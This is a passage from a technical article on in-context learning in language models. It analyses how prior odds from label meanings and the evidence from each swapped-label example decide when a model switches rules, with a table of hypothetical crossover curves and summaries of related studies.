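With swapped labels the two parts almost cancel, so these models are close to their crossover at twelve examples. The part from word meaning corresponds to prior odds of only about 9 to 1 in Llama and 15 to 1 in SmolLM3, but each example adds only 0.22 to 0.24 nats of evidence. The ordinary and swapped rules disagree on every sentence, so even if 5% of the labels were wrong, an ideal predictor would gain 2.65 nats per example and need only one or two examples to overcome those odds. The crossover comes late in these models more because each example adds little evidence than because the prior is extreme.

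These numbers are rough. If a model is unsure which class a sentence belongs to, both parts shrink, and the real prior odds could be longer than 15 to 1. The ratio between the parts and the estimated crossover should be less affected. Repeating the measurement with more examples would test whether word meaning acts as a fixed prior. If it does, its part should stay the same while the part from the examples grows in proportion to their number.

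Gao and Gao also found that the two parts depend on largely different components. The attention heads that look up labels in the prompt carry the part from the examples, and the part from word meaning lies outside that circuit. Some heads that hardly matter for arbitrary labels become useful when the labels are ordinary words. A test with *foo* and *bar* may therefore underestimate how much evidence a model gets from swapped labels.

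### Strong prior, weak evidence or missing task

A model that fails to follow swapped labels at one prompt length might have a strong prior against the swapped rule, get little evidence from each example, or lack that rule entirely. The table shows how often a predictor would give the swapped answer in each case. The ordinary rule gives that answer 5% of the time, and the swapped rule gives it 95%. With the strong prior, the odds start at 9,999 to 1 against the swapped rule, and each example adds 0.92 nats of evidence for it. With weak evidence, the odds start at 9 to 1 and each example adds 0.22 nats. When the rule is missing, the starting odds and the evidence per example are the same as in the weak-evidence case, but the predictor can only switch from the ordinary rule to guessing.

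| Examples | Strong prior | Weak evidence | Missing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 6% | 28% | 16% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% | 39% |
| 20 | 95% | 86% | 46% |
| 40 | 95% | 95% | 50% |

A gradual rise in the curve suggests weak evidence rather than a strong prior. For a task missing from the pretraining data, the curve levels off at chance. A strong prior and weak evidence give identical results at ten examples, so a test at a single prompt length can't distinguish them. Krishna Kumar's curves on film reviews mostly rise early and slowly, as they would with weak evidence, but averaging over prompts with different crossover points would also make a steep rise look gradual.

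Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary labels more slowly and swapped labels slowest, the order that priors would produce. But predictions for swapped labels stopped improving while still much less certain than those for ordinary labels, even in the longest prompts the models could take. A fixed prior can't cause this plateau, because a steady supply of evidence would eventually outweigh it. The models may have learned the swapped rule badly, or they may have stopped accumulating evidence, as happens when a model discounts earlier examples.

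In tasks with more than two labels, a wrong answer can fit neither the ordinary rule nor the one in the examples. For news topics, Krishna Kumar replaced each of four labels with the next one in a cycle. After eight examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the shifted label 20.8%, and an answer that fit neither 35.3%. With correct examples, only 14.4% of its answers were wrong. The shifted examples weakened the ordinary rule without establishing the new one, which is consistent with the model having learned the shifted task badly or not at all. A cyclic shift of topic names is presumably much rarer in text than a simple reversal.

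Small models can stop following a word's ordinary meaning after a few examples if those examples fit a simpler rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, eight examples that all had the same label, which was the wrong answer for the test item. On a task with the labels *dog* and *cat*, accuracy fell to 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were split equally between the two labels. A rule that always gives the same label is simple, and repetition is common in text, so the rule probably has a high prior. The difficulty with swapped labels must therefore come partly from the swapped rule itself, not only from the strength of the labels' ordinary meanings.

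In another test, Liu drew the labels from five unrelated words such as *foo* and *vex*. Four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and *dog* less than 0.2%. Liu considers this inconsistent with Bayesian inference, because varied nonsense should be uninformative. But the labels are strong evidence about the vocabulary of the answers, even though they don't indicate which animal an item describes. Eight such labels would be almost impossible under a rule that answers only *dog* or *cat*, so an ideal predictor would abandon that rule too.
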